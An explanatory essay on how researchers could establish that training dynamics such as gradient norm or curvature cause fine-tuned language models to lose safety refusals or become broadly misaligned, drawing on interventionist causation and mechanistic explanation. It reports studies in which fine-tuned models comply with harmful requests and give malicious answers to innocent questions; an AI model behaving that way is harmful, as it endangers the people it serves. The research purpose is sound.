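# What evidence would confirm a training-dynamics explanation of an alignment failure

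## What does a training-dynamics explanation claim?

A training-dynamics explanation of an alignment failure traces a language model's misbehaviour to something that happened during training. An alignment failure here is harmful or unintended behaviour that safety training should have prevented. Most such explanations concern fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to.

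A much-discussed example comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They asked why a few steps of fine-tuning can turn a model that refuses dangerous requests into one that answers them. Put simply, their explanation is that safety fails because the gradients on the first few tokens of the answer are large.

### Tokens, losses and gradients

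Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08.

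During training, the true next token is known, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.82 if the next token is *all* and 2.53 if it is *that*.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved. The length of this vector is the gradient norm. A training step then moves every weight a little way against the gradient:

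new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry

If the developer sets the learning rate to 0.00001 and a weight's gradient entry is 3, the weight falls by 0.00003. In practice, most developers use optimisers that rescale the gradient before applying it, so doubling the whole gradient need not double the step. But a token with a large gradient reliably influences the direction of the step more than its neighbours do.

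Loss and gradient norm usually rise together, as an example with a two-token vocabulary shows. Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives *Sorry* a probability of 0.9 and *Sure* 0.1. If the fine-tuning text begins with *Sure*, the loss is 2.30, and the gradient with respect to the two raw scores behind these probabilities has a length of 1.27. If the text begins with *Sorry*, the loss is 0.11 and the gradient's length is 0.14. A large gradient on a token therefore mostly reflects the low probability the model gave that token, as a high loss does. If both curves peak at the same place, the two peaks are not independent pieces of evidence.

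### Safety training and its undoing

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe three stages of training a chat model. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text. Instruction tuning continues with the same loss on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and trains the model to produce the better kind. Safety training happens in the last two stages. In the textbook's example, someone asks how to embezzle money. The preferred answer is a refusal that calls embezzlement a felony, while the rejected answer starts to help. Teaching a model to refuse doesn't take much data. The textbook describes work in which mixing 500 safety examples into a large instruction dataset substantially reduced a model's harmfulness.

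Fine-tuning by a later user applies the same loss and the same kind of step to new data, and it may update every weight. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, for each large weight matrix. The model adds the product of A and B to the original matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

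To test whether a model is still safe, researchers send it a fixed set of harmful requests and have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether each answer complies. The attack success rate is the share of requests the model complies with. The name is misleading because researchers also use it when nobody has attacked the model. For example, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

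The other common yardstick is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each token one takes its new probability, multiplies by the logarithm of new over old, and adds up the results. Say the model above moves from 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split. Then the divergence of the new distribution from the old is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

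Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so the order matters. The measure also doesn't show which way the model moved. A model that starts evenly split between *Sorry* and *Sure* and moves to 0.9 for *Sorry* has diverged by the same amount as one that moves to 0.9 for *Sure*, although the first has become safer and the second more dangerous.

Besides loss of refusal, researchers try to explain emergent misalignment in this way, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that models with emergent misalignment typically still refuse openly harmful requests, yet give malicious answers to innocent questions.

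### A chain with four links

The claim about large gradients has a structure that recurs across the literature. Data and training settings produce some training quantity, meaning anything measured while a model trains, such as loss, gradient norm or divergence from the starting model. That quantity changes the model internally, and the change produces the behaviour. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the same sequence, from the data through the optimisation process and the model's internal structure to its behaviour on new inputs. They argue that alignment research needs a much better understanding of the middle steps.

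Authors fill in the chain differently. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses curvature where Qi and colleagues use gradient norm. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. In this account, the first fine-tuning steps run at right angles to the directions safety depends on, and curvature then bends the path into them. Guo and colleagues also invoke curvature, but they focus on its growth in the model's last layers.

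| Account | Data and settings | Training quantity | Change inside the model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | A few steps of fine-tuning | Gradient norm on the first tokens | New probabilities for the first tokens | Compliance with harmful requests |
| *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* | Fine-tuning on an unrelated task | Curvature of the fine-tuning loss | Weights drift in safety-sensitive directions | Broken guardrails |
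| Guo and colleagues | 100 harmless examples | Curvature in the last layers | Signs of harm no longer lead to refusal | Compliance with harmful requests |

The explanation in the top row is incomplete because it doesn't specify what changed in the weights or internal states to shift the first-token probabilities. Those probabilities describe the model's output, and a shift from *Sorry* to *Sure* is already close to the behaviour that needs explaining.

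Each arrow between neighbouring links is a separate causal claim, and evidence for one gives little support to the next. The arrow from data and settings to the training quantity is the easiest to test, since one can change the dataset or the learning rate and measure again. Even so, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that many claims about which datasets cause the most misalignment don't account for simple settings such as the learning rate. In most of their runs, misalignment rose as the loss on the training data fell, so a dataset may look especially corrupting only because the model learned it more thoroughly under the particular settings used.

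Showing that the quantity caused the internal change is much harder, because a gradient depends on the weights, the data and the loss together, and whatever alters it tends to alter something else. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a simple test that leaves the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss. Safety improved, though the damage extended beyond those tokens. But leaving tokens out removes their gradients along with everything the model would have learned from them, so we can't tell from the result whether the damage came from the size of the gradients or from what the model learned from those tokens.

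The direction of causation is also a concern. Guo and colleagues measure curvature from the gradients of refusal text and find that it grows 11.2-fold in the last layer after fine-tuning. As the arithmetic for *Sorry* and *Sure* shows, refusal text produces larger gradients once a model has stopped refusing. Some of that growth may therefore be a result of the failure rather than a cause of it.

Researchers usually test the link from internal change to behaviour with activation patching. They replace a model's internal state during a run with the state from another model and see whether the answer changes. Guo and colleagues did this between the safe model and its fine-tuned version, and concluded that the late layers control whether the model refuses or complies. Even if they are right, this doesn't show how training changed the late layers, or whether curvature had anything to do with it.

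Other experiments link training data to behaviour without examining the gradients in between. If fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misbehave and fine-tuning on otherwise similar secure code does not, the difference in the data caused the difference in behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines the gradients too. In models with emergent misalignment, the gradients of the insecure-code examples point in similar directions to those of the harmful outputs. This similarity separates insecure from closely matched secure examples with a score (AUC) of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The association is striking and might help people filter datasets, but it does not establish that gradient similarity causes the misbehaviour, because the content of the examples could be producing both.

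Different kinds of evidence can point to different conclusions about the same hypothesis. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop over training, describes an example from outside safety in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in sentences, has components that specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Saphra's group tested whether this specialisation gives the model its grasp of grammar. Across 25 independently trained copies, they found no significant correlation between the strength of the specialisation and grammatical ability. But when they followed three training runs from start to finish, the specialisation appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps in, and grammatical ability jumped right after it. They then intervened in training, and found that suppressing the specialisation left the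 model persistently poor at grammar, while promoting it made both jumps happen earlier. Anyone who had relied on the correlation alone would have dropped a hypothesis that the experiment later supported. The experiment still doesn't show what in the data gave rise to the specialisation.

### Three different things to explain

"Why did safety fail?" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always make clear which of them they are answering.

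A training-dynamics explanation can address a type of failure, such as why harmless fine-tuning ever weakens refusal. It then has to hold wherever that failure occurs. Guo and colleagues use this requirement to argue against gradient conflict, a popular explanation in which a few outlying examples push the weights against the directions that preserve safety. They fine-tuned separately on the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting examples and a random selection, and safety broke down to a comparable degree each time. They conclude that such outliers are sufficient for the collapse but not necessary.

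The question can also be why one dataset damages safety and another does not. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* asks why tasks that look alike differ so much in their effect on safety. These differences depend on the model as well as the dataset. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Database queries raised it to 15.4%, and school mathematics only to 3.3%. With Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a model of similar size from Google, the same three datasets left the rate between 2.0% and 2.9%, barely above its starting point of 1.8%. If gradients on the first tokens were large in all six runs, their size could not explain why two runs did much more damage than the other four. The explanation would need evidence that the gradients varied with the damage, and a reason to think that this variation mattered.

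A training-dynamics explanation can also be about a single model, as when a developer wants to know why theirs misbehaves. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the same training recipe produces different models with different seeds. Saphra, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, points out that small events early in training can send a model down a path from which it cannot recover. An explanation that holds for the recipe on average may therefore be false for the developer's model.

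The difference between explaining a single case and explaining a type is clearest in data attribution, the attempt to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Examples that come late in training have more influence. Researchers can therefore ask about an example's average effect over many reshuffled runs, or about its effect on one particular model, given the actual order of that model's training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers commonly confuse these two questions. They add that anyone who averages a finding over seeds is treating the details of single runs as noise, often without noticing.

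### Why the origin of a behaviour matters

In a position paper, Biderman and colleagues criticize developers' habit of patching finished models when they misbehave. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which drew mostly white men when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied without changing the model.

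"Why did a model do X on Y input" is a different question from "Why did the model develop this behavior?" The first is about one answer from a finished model. The second is about the process that produced the model, and its answer can also apply to other models that the same process would produce. Such an answer is developmental, or what philosophers would call etiological.

They also propose three increasingly demanding signs that a field is making progress. Researchers should become able to predict a property of a model from its training setup, then to intervene when a run is heading somewhere bad, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Biderman and colleagues call these abilities necessary for understanding but not sufficient, and this qualification is important for safety research. Researchers could predict a property by fitting a curve to past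 runs without knowing what drives it, or find a safe recipe by trying enough of them. A gradient measurement that forecasts which fine-tuning runs will go wrong would be very useful, but it could still be a symptom of the failure's cause rather than the cause itself.

Some safety researchers would reply that harm is happening now and that fixes are needed before there is a theory. Biderman and colleagues grant that short-term fixes are often necessary, but argue that many recurring failures result directly from the habit of patching. This is itself a causal claim about how failures arise, and they support it by citing known failures, without testing it themselves. Their programme seems better supported by the more modest argument that a patch that works for unknown reasons gives little guidance about the next model or dataset.

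Saphra, one of the paper's co-authors, argued for studying development in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. She draws a comparison with biology, where a trait may be a leftover that no longer does anything, like the human tailbone. Neural networks have such leftovers too. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look indispensable, but she told Quanta Magazine that performance improved when researchers kept them from forming during training. She does not think that observing training is enough. "Causal claims require interventions!" she writes. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance, for example, deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics.

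## When does a training quantity count as a cause?

Exposing bacteria to an antibiotic shows what the antibiotic does only if the exposure changes nothing else that affects them. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on this kind of requirement. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Most of the theory is about what "in the right way" means, and claims about gradients have difficulty meeting that condition.

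Woodward's survey of such theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, uses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the probability of a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(storm | reading = low) for the probability of a storm when someone sees a low reading, and P(storm | do(reading = low)) for the probability when someone forces the reading down.

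Measuring gradients during fine-tuning and then testing the models gives a "seeing" probability, which is how often models misbehave when their gradients happened to be large. A confounder, meaning a common cause of the large gradients and the misbehavior, can produce the same correlation as a real effect. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that internal states may accurately predict whether a model will refuse only because something in an earlier layer affects both those states and the refusal.

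### What counts as an intervention

In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Michael Baumgartner quotes Woodward's definition of direct and contributing causes. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables in the set stay fixed. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed.

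Training affects a finished model's behaviour only through the final weights, so two runs that end with the same weights produce models that behave identically, even if their gradients differed in size. If a causal analysis includes the final weights as a variable, gradient norm therefore can't be a direct cause of misbehaviour. It can still be a contributing cause if it changes the weights and that change affects the behaviour.

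A contributing cause may also have no overall effect. Suppose the fine-tuning data mixes harmful answers with refusals. Larger gradients might make the model learn from both faster, adding 20 percentage points of misbehaviour through the harmful answers and removing 20 through the refusals. An experiment that compared only final misbehaviour would find no effect, even though gradient size influenced misbehaviour in both ways.

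The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions that an intervention on X has to meet before it can show whether X causes Y. In training terms, with gradient norm as X and misbehaviour as Y, they come to this:

1. The intervention alone sets X. A researcher would have to rescale the gradient to a chosen length at every step, so that the data and the weights no longer influence its length.
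2. The intervention has no route to Y that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they expect to. The test that left the first five tokens out of the loss broke it too, by also removing what they teach.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by another route. If engineers limit gradients only in runs whose data look dangerous, those runs will probably misbehave more than the others, and limiting gradients will look harmful. Deciding by coin flip avoids the problem.
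4. Other causes of Y keep their values. The two runs being compared need the same starting model, the same data and the same number of steps, among other things.

The 2003 book's version of the last condition requires the intervention to be statistically independent of other causes of Y. This version suits training better because runs with different seeds differ in many small ways that nobody can hold fixed. With random assignment and enough runs, these differences should average out.

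An intervention is fat-handed if it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. This is the usual risk in fine-tuning, because almost anything that affects gradients also affects how much the model learns.

Researchers can relax the first condition. The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines describe "soft" interventions, which add an independent source of variation to X without cutting X off from its usual causes. The encyclopedia's example is an experiment that gives people random amounts of money on top of what they already earn. Multiplying the loss by a randomly chosen factor is a soft intervention on gradient norm. The norm still depends on the weights and the data, but part of its variation comes from the researcher's random factor.

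### A worked example

Let D be 1 if a fine-tuning dataset has some suspect property, such as containing insecure code, and 0 if it doesn't. Let G be the gradient norm and B the rate at which the finished model misbehaves. Suppose measurements show that

G = 1 + 3D

so the norm is 1 on ordinary data and 4 on suspect data. Here are two hypotheses about the misbehaviour:

Common cause: B = 5% + 60% × D

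Chain: B = 5% + 20% × (G − 1)

Under the common-cause hypothesis, the data produce both the large gradients and the misbehaviour, and the gradients don't contribute to the misbehaviour. Under the chain hypothesis, the data cause the misbehaviour by making the gradients large. Both hypotheses predict the same misbehaviour rates, 5% on ordinary data and 65% on suspect data.

Separating the hypotheses requires an experiment that changes G while leaving D alone. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because D and G always move together and no statistical adjustment can separate their contributions. Swapping the datasets in a controlled experiment would establish that D is a cause, but the swap adds 60 points under both hypotheses, so the role of G would remain as uncertain as before.

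| Experiment | B under common cause | B under chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, G = 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Suspect data, G = 4 | 65% | 65% |
| Suspect data, holding G at 1 | 65% | 5% |
| Ordinary data, raising G to 4 | 5% | 65% |

Suppose that holding G down is fat-handed, because with such small gradients the model doesn't learn its fine-tuning task in the usual number of steps. Bad data can hardly corrupt a model that hasn't learned from them, so under the common-cause hypothesis B should be 5% + 60% × D × L, where L is 1 if the model has learned the task and 0 if it hasn't. Holding G at 1 on suspect data then gives 5% under both hypotheses. A fall in misbehaviour from 65% to 5% therefore fits the common-cause hypothesis as well as it fits the chain, though a researcher may think it has confirmed the chain.

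A remedy is to keep training, with G still at 1, until the model does the task as well as the original did. L then returns to 1, and the predictions separate again, to 65% under common cause and 5% under the chain. The extra steps may have an effect themselves, so it's worth adding a run with the same extra steps and normal gradients.

Equalising task performance also changes the question. If large gradients cause harm by making the model learn the data, then learning is a mediator, a variable through which the cause works, and holding it fixed removes the effect being tested. B would return to 65%, even though lowering G prevented misbehaviour at the original number of steps. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the one without equal performance measures the total effect of G, while the one with equal performance measures any effect G has apart from learning. Papers that blame gradients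 for a safety failure presumably claim more than that a model misbehaves less when it learns less from bad data, so they need the comparison at equal performance.

### Invariance, specificity and proportionality

Woodward's definition counts a great many things as causes. The learning rate and the electricity supply are both causes of every fine-tuning failure, since setting the learning rate to zero or cutting the power would have prevented them all. Woodward and others use further standards, which are mostly matters of degree, to pick out the causes that explain more.

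A relation is invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the cause. Invariance is a central requirement in Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997). The link between a barometer and a storm isn't invariant, because it fails when someone moves the needle. A relation can also be invariant over a limited range. The chain hypothesis above can't hold for any G over 5.75, where B would pass 100%, but it may still be correct for G between 1 and 4. It also matters whether the relation holds when the background changes, such as with a different model, learning rate or seed. A formula fitted to Llama-2 alone might fail on Gemma, which stayed almost as safe through the same fine-tuning in Qi and colleagues' tests.

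Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of specificity. In the first, a specific cause is like a radio's tuning dial, where each position gives a different station, while an unspecific cause is more like the power switch. Under the chain hypothesis, G is a dial, because norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give misbehaviour rates of 5%, 25%, 45% and 65%. An experiment that only switches gradients off can't show this, so researchers need to try several intermediate levels. In the second meaning, a specific cause has few other effects. Lowering gradients on certain tokens would be specific in this sense if it preserved refusals without changing the model's fluency or task performance.

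Under the philosopher Stephen Yablo's criterion of proportionality, an explanation should be neither too narrow nor too broad. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "It was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. "It was coloured" is too broad, because the pigeon would have ignored blue. "Gradients on the first five tokens were large" may fail in the same two ways. It is too narrow if large gradients anywhere in a harmful answer do the same damage, and too broad if the damage comes only from those gradients on the first five tokens that make refusal less likely.

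### Why gradients are hard to change

The worked example assumes a researcher can hold G at 1, but in a real run a researcher can change the gradient only by changing the weights, the data or the loss. Starting from different weights means studying a different model, which may have been more or less safe to begin with. Changing the data changes D. The remaining options are to change the loss, or to leave the computed gradient as it is and alter the update, for example by clipping, which shortens any gradient over a maximum length before the weights are updated. Because the model still produced the large gradient, clipping tests only whether the size of the step matters.

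Neural networks are easier to experiment on than brains or economies in one respect, because researchers can measure and alter a network's smallest variables with perfect precision, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. For example, a few lines of code can overwrite the gradient before the optimiser uses it. The difficulty is usually in finding a change that alters the gradient's size without altering what the model learns.

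Multiplying the loss by ten makes every gradient exactly ten times as long without changing the data or the starting weights. The effect on the steps depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, each step also becomes ten times as long, as *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) sets out, but with Adam, a very widely used optimiser, the steps hardly change.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the method as follows. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient entries, m, and a running average of their squares, v. With the default settings, each step keeps 90% of the old m and adds 10% of the new entry, and keeps 99.9% of the old v and adds 0.1% of the new square. After a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, the update is

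new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is 0.00000001 and prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies m by 10 and v by 100. The square root of v therefore also grows by 10, and the two factors cancel.

If a weight's gradient entry is steady at 0.002, the fraction m / (√v + ε) is 0.999995. Multiplying the loss by ten raises the entry to 0.02 and the fraction to 0.9999995, so a tenfold increase in gradient norm lengthens the step by less than 0.001%.

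The cancellation is exact only if ε is zero and the factor stays constant for the whole run, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) specifies. For gradient entries as small as ε, a tenfold increase would raise the fraction from 0.5 to 0.91. Changing the factor partway through has a larger effect. If the gradient has been steady for a long time, then jumps tenfold and stays there, the next step is 1.8 times its usual length because m adapts faster than v. By about the seventeenth step, the multiple reaches 5.2, and it then drifts back to 1 over several thousand steps. A surge of large gradients within a run can therefore matter under Adam, even though gradients that are larger by a constant factor throughout do not. Clipping before Adam also breaks the cancellation, because a larger loss pushes more batches over the limit.

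This counts against the chain hypothesis if G means overall gradient norm. Suppose we train on ordinary data and multiply the loss by four. G rises from 1 to 4, so if the hypothesis is right, B should rise to 65%. But under Adam the model makes practically the same updates as before, so B should stay near 5%, apart from variation between seeds. Plain gradient descent doesn't support the hypothesis either. If the steps are small, dividing every gradient by four and taking four times as many steps moves the weights along nearly the same path, so overall gradient size mainly determines how fast the model moves along it.

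According to *Dissecting Adam* (2017), Adam's update to each weight depends on the sign of the weight's gradient and how consistent that gradient is over time. A weight whose gradient alternates between 3 and −3 hardly moves, while one with a steady gradient of 0.003 moves by the full learning rate at every step.

The size of one token's gradient relative to another's can determine whether a weight rises or falls. A training step adds up the contributions of many tokens. Suppose that for some weight the first token of the answer contributes 3 to the gradient and the later tokens together contribute −1. The total is 2, and if this continues, Adam lowers the weight by about one learning rate per step. Multiplying the whole loss by ten makes the total 20, but the weight falls just as fast. Cutting only the first token's contribution from 3 to 0.5 makes the total −0.5, so the weight rises.

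Overall gradient size and relative size across tokens are therefore different candidate causes, and evidence about one needn't bear on the other. The Adam argument counts against the idea that a dataset is dangerous because its gradients are larger overall, but not against the claim that gradients are larger on the first few tokens than on later ones, which is about relative size. Relative size is the more plausible cause, but it is harder to test. Multiplying the whole loss is a clean intervention, while reweighting particular tokens changes how much the model learns from each of them and so is easily fat-handed.

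### Are interventions on gradient norm well defined?

The gradient norm reduces billions of numbers to one, so many different gradients have the same norm. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use total cholesterol to show why this kind of summary can mislead. In their hypothetical example, LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The risk of heart disease at a "medium" total is 0.8 if LDL is high and HDL is low, but 0.1 if LDL is low and HDL is high. Changing a patient's total to medium therefore has no single effect on risk. A randomised trial of one drug would produce one of these figures without revealing that a different drug might produce the other.

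Reducing a gradient's norm to a given value can mean several different experiments, which could easily have different results. Suppose a gradient has two entries, 3 in a direction that safety depends on and 4 in a direction irrelevant to it, so its norm is 5. The norm can be reduced to 4 in at least three ways. Shrinking both entries in proportion leaves a push of 2.4 against safety. Deleting the first entry leaves no push against safety. Cutting the second entry to about 2.65 leaves the full push of 3.

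*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) concludes from cases like this that when a variable is an average of smaller ones, an intervention on it is not well defined, and that even the direction of causation may depend on which actions are available. Selecting runs whose norm happened to be 4, instead of intervening, does not solve the problem. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that if a confounder links the components to the outcome, selecting on their total will suggest an effect even when none of the components has one.

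In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward accepts the worry about ambiguity and so counts a summary variable as a cause only if its effect is the same, or almost the same, however its value comes about. Temperature meets this requirement because nearly all of the countless molecular arrangements that give a gas the same temperature have the same effect on its pressure. Total cholesterol would meet it too if both ways of reaching a medium level carried a risk of 0.3, as they do in another of Spirtes and Scheines' examples. Researchers can test whether gradient norm meets it by lowering the norm in several ways, keeping task performance equal each time, and checking whether misbehaviour falls by the same amount.

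Whether a training quantity counts as a cause may depend on the outcome. Gradient norm might be a good cause of a run becoming unstable but a poor one of lost refusals. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) suggests defining a summary quantity by grouping detailed states that have the same effect on the outcome. In fine-tuning, this would mean grouping gradients by their effect on refusal. There is no particular reason to expect gradients in the same group to have the same norm.

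Baumgartner's more radical objection comes from the debate over whether mental states can cause anything, given that brain states already do, but it also applies to training quantities. To show that gradient norm causes misbehaviour, we have to change the norm while holding fixed all other causes of misbehaviour, except those on the path from the norm to the misbehaviour. The full gradient vector is one of the causes we have to hold fixed, and we can't change a vector's length without changing the vector. So no proper intervention on the norm exists, which means that the norm causes nothing by Woodward's definition.

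Baumgartner rejects the analogous conclusion about minds, and takes it as a sign that one of the premises is wrong. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues that the mistake is holding fixed the details that make up a summary variable. Intervening on the variable also changes those details, but they are not confounders. This seems right for gradients, because a confounder is a separate thing that might have produced the effect instead, and a vector isn't separate from its own length. Baumgartner replies that this revision allows summary variables to be causes but gives no way to establish that they are, since any effect could still be due to the details. In training, comparing several gradients of equal length answers most of this objection if misbehaviour depends on length and not on the other differences between them.

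On Woodward's view, two variables can be cause and effect, or rival causes, only if we could in principle set each to any of its values whatever the value of the other. (Philosophers of mechanism use another test, mutual manipulability, for the relation between a whole and its parts.) Loss and gradient size can fail Woodward's test. In the earlier example with only *Sorry* and *Sure*, if p is the probability of the correct token, the loss is −ln p and the length of the gradient on the scores is √2 × (1 − p). Fixing one fixes the other, so it makes no sense to ask which of them was responsible. In a full-sized model, the loss and the size of the gradient with respect to the weights can vary independently, so the question may have an answer.

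Some statisticians would drop claims about gradient norm altogether. Paul Holland and Donald Rubin hold that a causal claim is defective if nobody can say what changing the cause would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of claiming that being a raven causes blackness, which one could replace with a claim about the genes and biochemical pathways behind the pigment. Woodward is more permissive. He accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides even if no physical process could alter the moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way, because we can still use Newton's theory to work out what would happen. In fine-tuning, the update rule is known exactly, so a researcher can calculate how a substituted gradient would change the weights at the next step, but usually has to run the experiment to learn how it would change behaviour after thousands of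 steps. In practice the statisticians' advice is worth following. "Weighting the first five tokens a tenth as heavily reduces misbehaviour by 30 points at equal task performance" is a narrower claim than "large gradients cause misbehaviour", but it specifies a change that another group can make and check.

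## What more does a mechanistic explanation require?

If reweighting the first few tokens reduced misbehaviour, developers could use the result immediately. But they wouldn't know how the reweighting worked, so they couldn't tell when it would stop working. Many philosophers of science think a full explanation has to describe a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system that produce an outcome and what those parts do.

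Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, distinguishes models that explain from models that only predict. Ptolemy's epicycles predict where the planets will appear, but they don't explain why the planets move. Craver defends the distinction on practical grounds, since someone who knows the mechanism can work out what will happen when conditions change. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this after Povinelli turned the tube over, even though the trap was now on top and harmless. Similarly, a developer who clips gradients only because it worked on the last model could keep doing it when it no longer helps.

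### Entities, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the standard definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its main example is how a nerve cell's voltage rises. A spreading positive charge repels a corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the cell's membrane. That part rotates and opens a pore, sodium ions flow in, and the inside of the cell becomes more positive. The protein and the ions are entities, and repelling, rotating and flowing are activities. Organisation is how the entities are arranged and when each activity happens.

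If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name one. In the claim about the first few tokens, the first arrow runs from gradients to weights and stands for the optimiser's update rule. Qi and colleagues' account has a gap at the next arrow, from the weights to the first-token probabilities.

Every explanation also has to stop somewhere. Machamer and colleagues observe that neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions and leave out quantum physics. Choosing a stopping point is harder for language models, because researchers already know all the arithmetic at the lowest level. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could in principle write out a whole model as a single mathematical function and still not have explained its behaviour in any particular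 context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating a description in terms of matrix multiplication or next-token prediction as if it settled what mechanism is at work. The same fallacy can occur in explanations of training. "Gradient descent made harmful answers more probable" is true of nearly every fine-tuning failure, so it can't explain why one dataset does more damage than another.

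### Possible and actual mechanisms

An account can have no gaps and still be wrong. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on DNA, with amino acids, their building blocks, fitting into holes in the double helix. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA. The bases around each hole would give it a shape that fit a particular amino acid, and the order of the holes would determine the order of the amino acids.

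This account named entities and activities that could have put amino acids in order, and it fitted the evidence of the time. Researchers then found that DNA sequences differed greatly between species, but the RNA in ribosomes, which contain most of a cell's RNA, was very similar. RNA that similar was unlikely to have holes different enough to produce such different proteins. Biologists later found that a separate molecule, messenger RNA, carries the order of amino acids, and that the matching happens through hydrogen bonds.

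Craver would call Watson's proposal a how-possibly model, which describes parts and activities that could produce an outcome. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it. How-plausibly models lie in between and are more or less consistent with what researchers know about the parts. A model can get the outcome right without explaining how it is produced. A slide rule, for example, multiplies correctly but doesn't explain how people multiply. The evidence that refuted Watson's proposed holes was about the RNA rather than the finished proteins.

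Mathematical accounts of safety loss often start as how-possibly models. For example, a proof might show that, under its assumptions, curvature can bend the path of fine-tuning into directions that safety depends on. To show that this caused a real model's failure, researchers would have to find the bend in that model's training run and show that its timing and size fit the loss of refusals. They would also have to show that the model stays safe when they prevent the bend.

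### "Erosion", "routing" and "persona"

Machamer and colleagues call an account with known gaps a mechanism sketch. Sketches are useful because they show what researchers still have to find out. Craver warns that filler terms such as "activate", "encode", "process" and "represent" can make people forget the gaps they cover. A filler term is harmless if everyone treats it as a placeholder, or if a specialist could replace it with a known activity, as with "coding" in DNA.

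We can test whether a word from the safety literature explains anything by trying to replace it with a description of what some part of the model does. If we can only replace it with a description of the behaviour we wanted to explain, the word adds nothing to the explanation.

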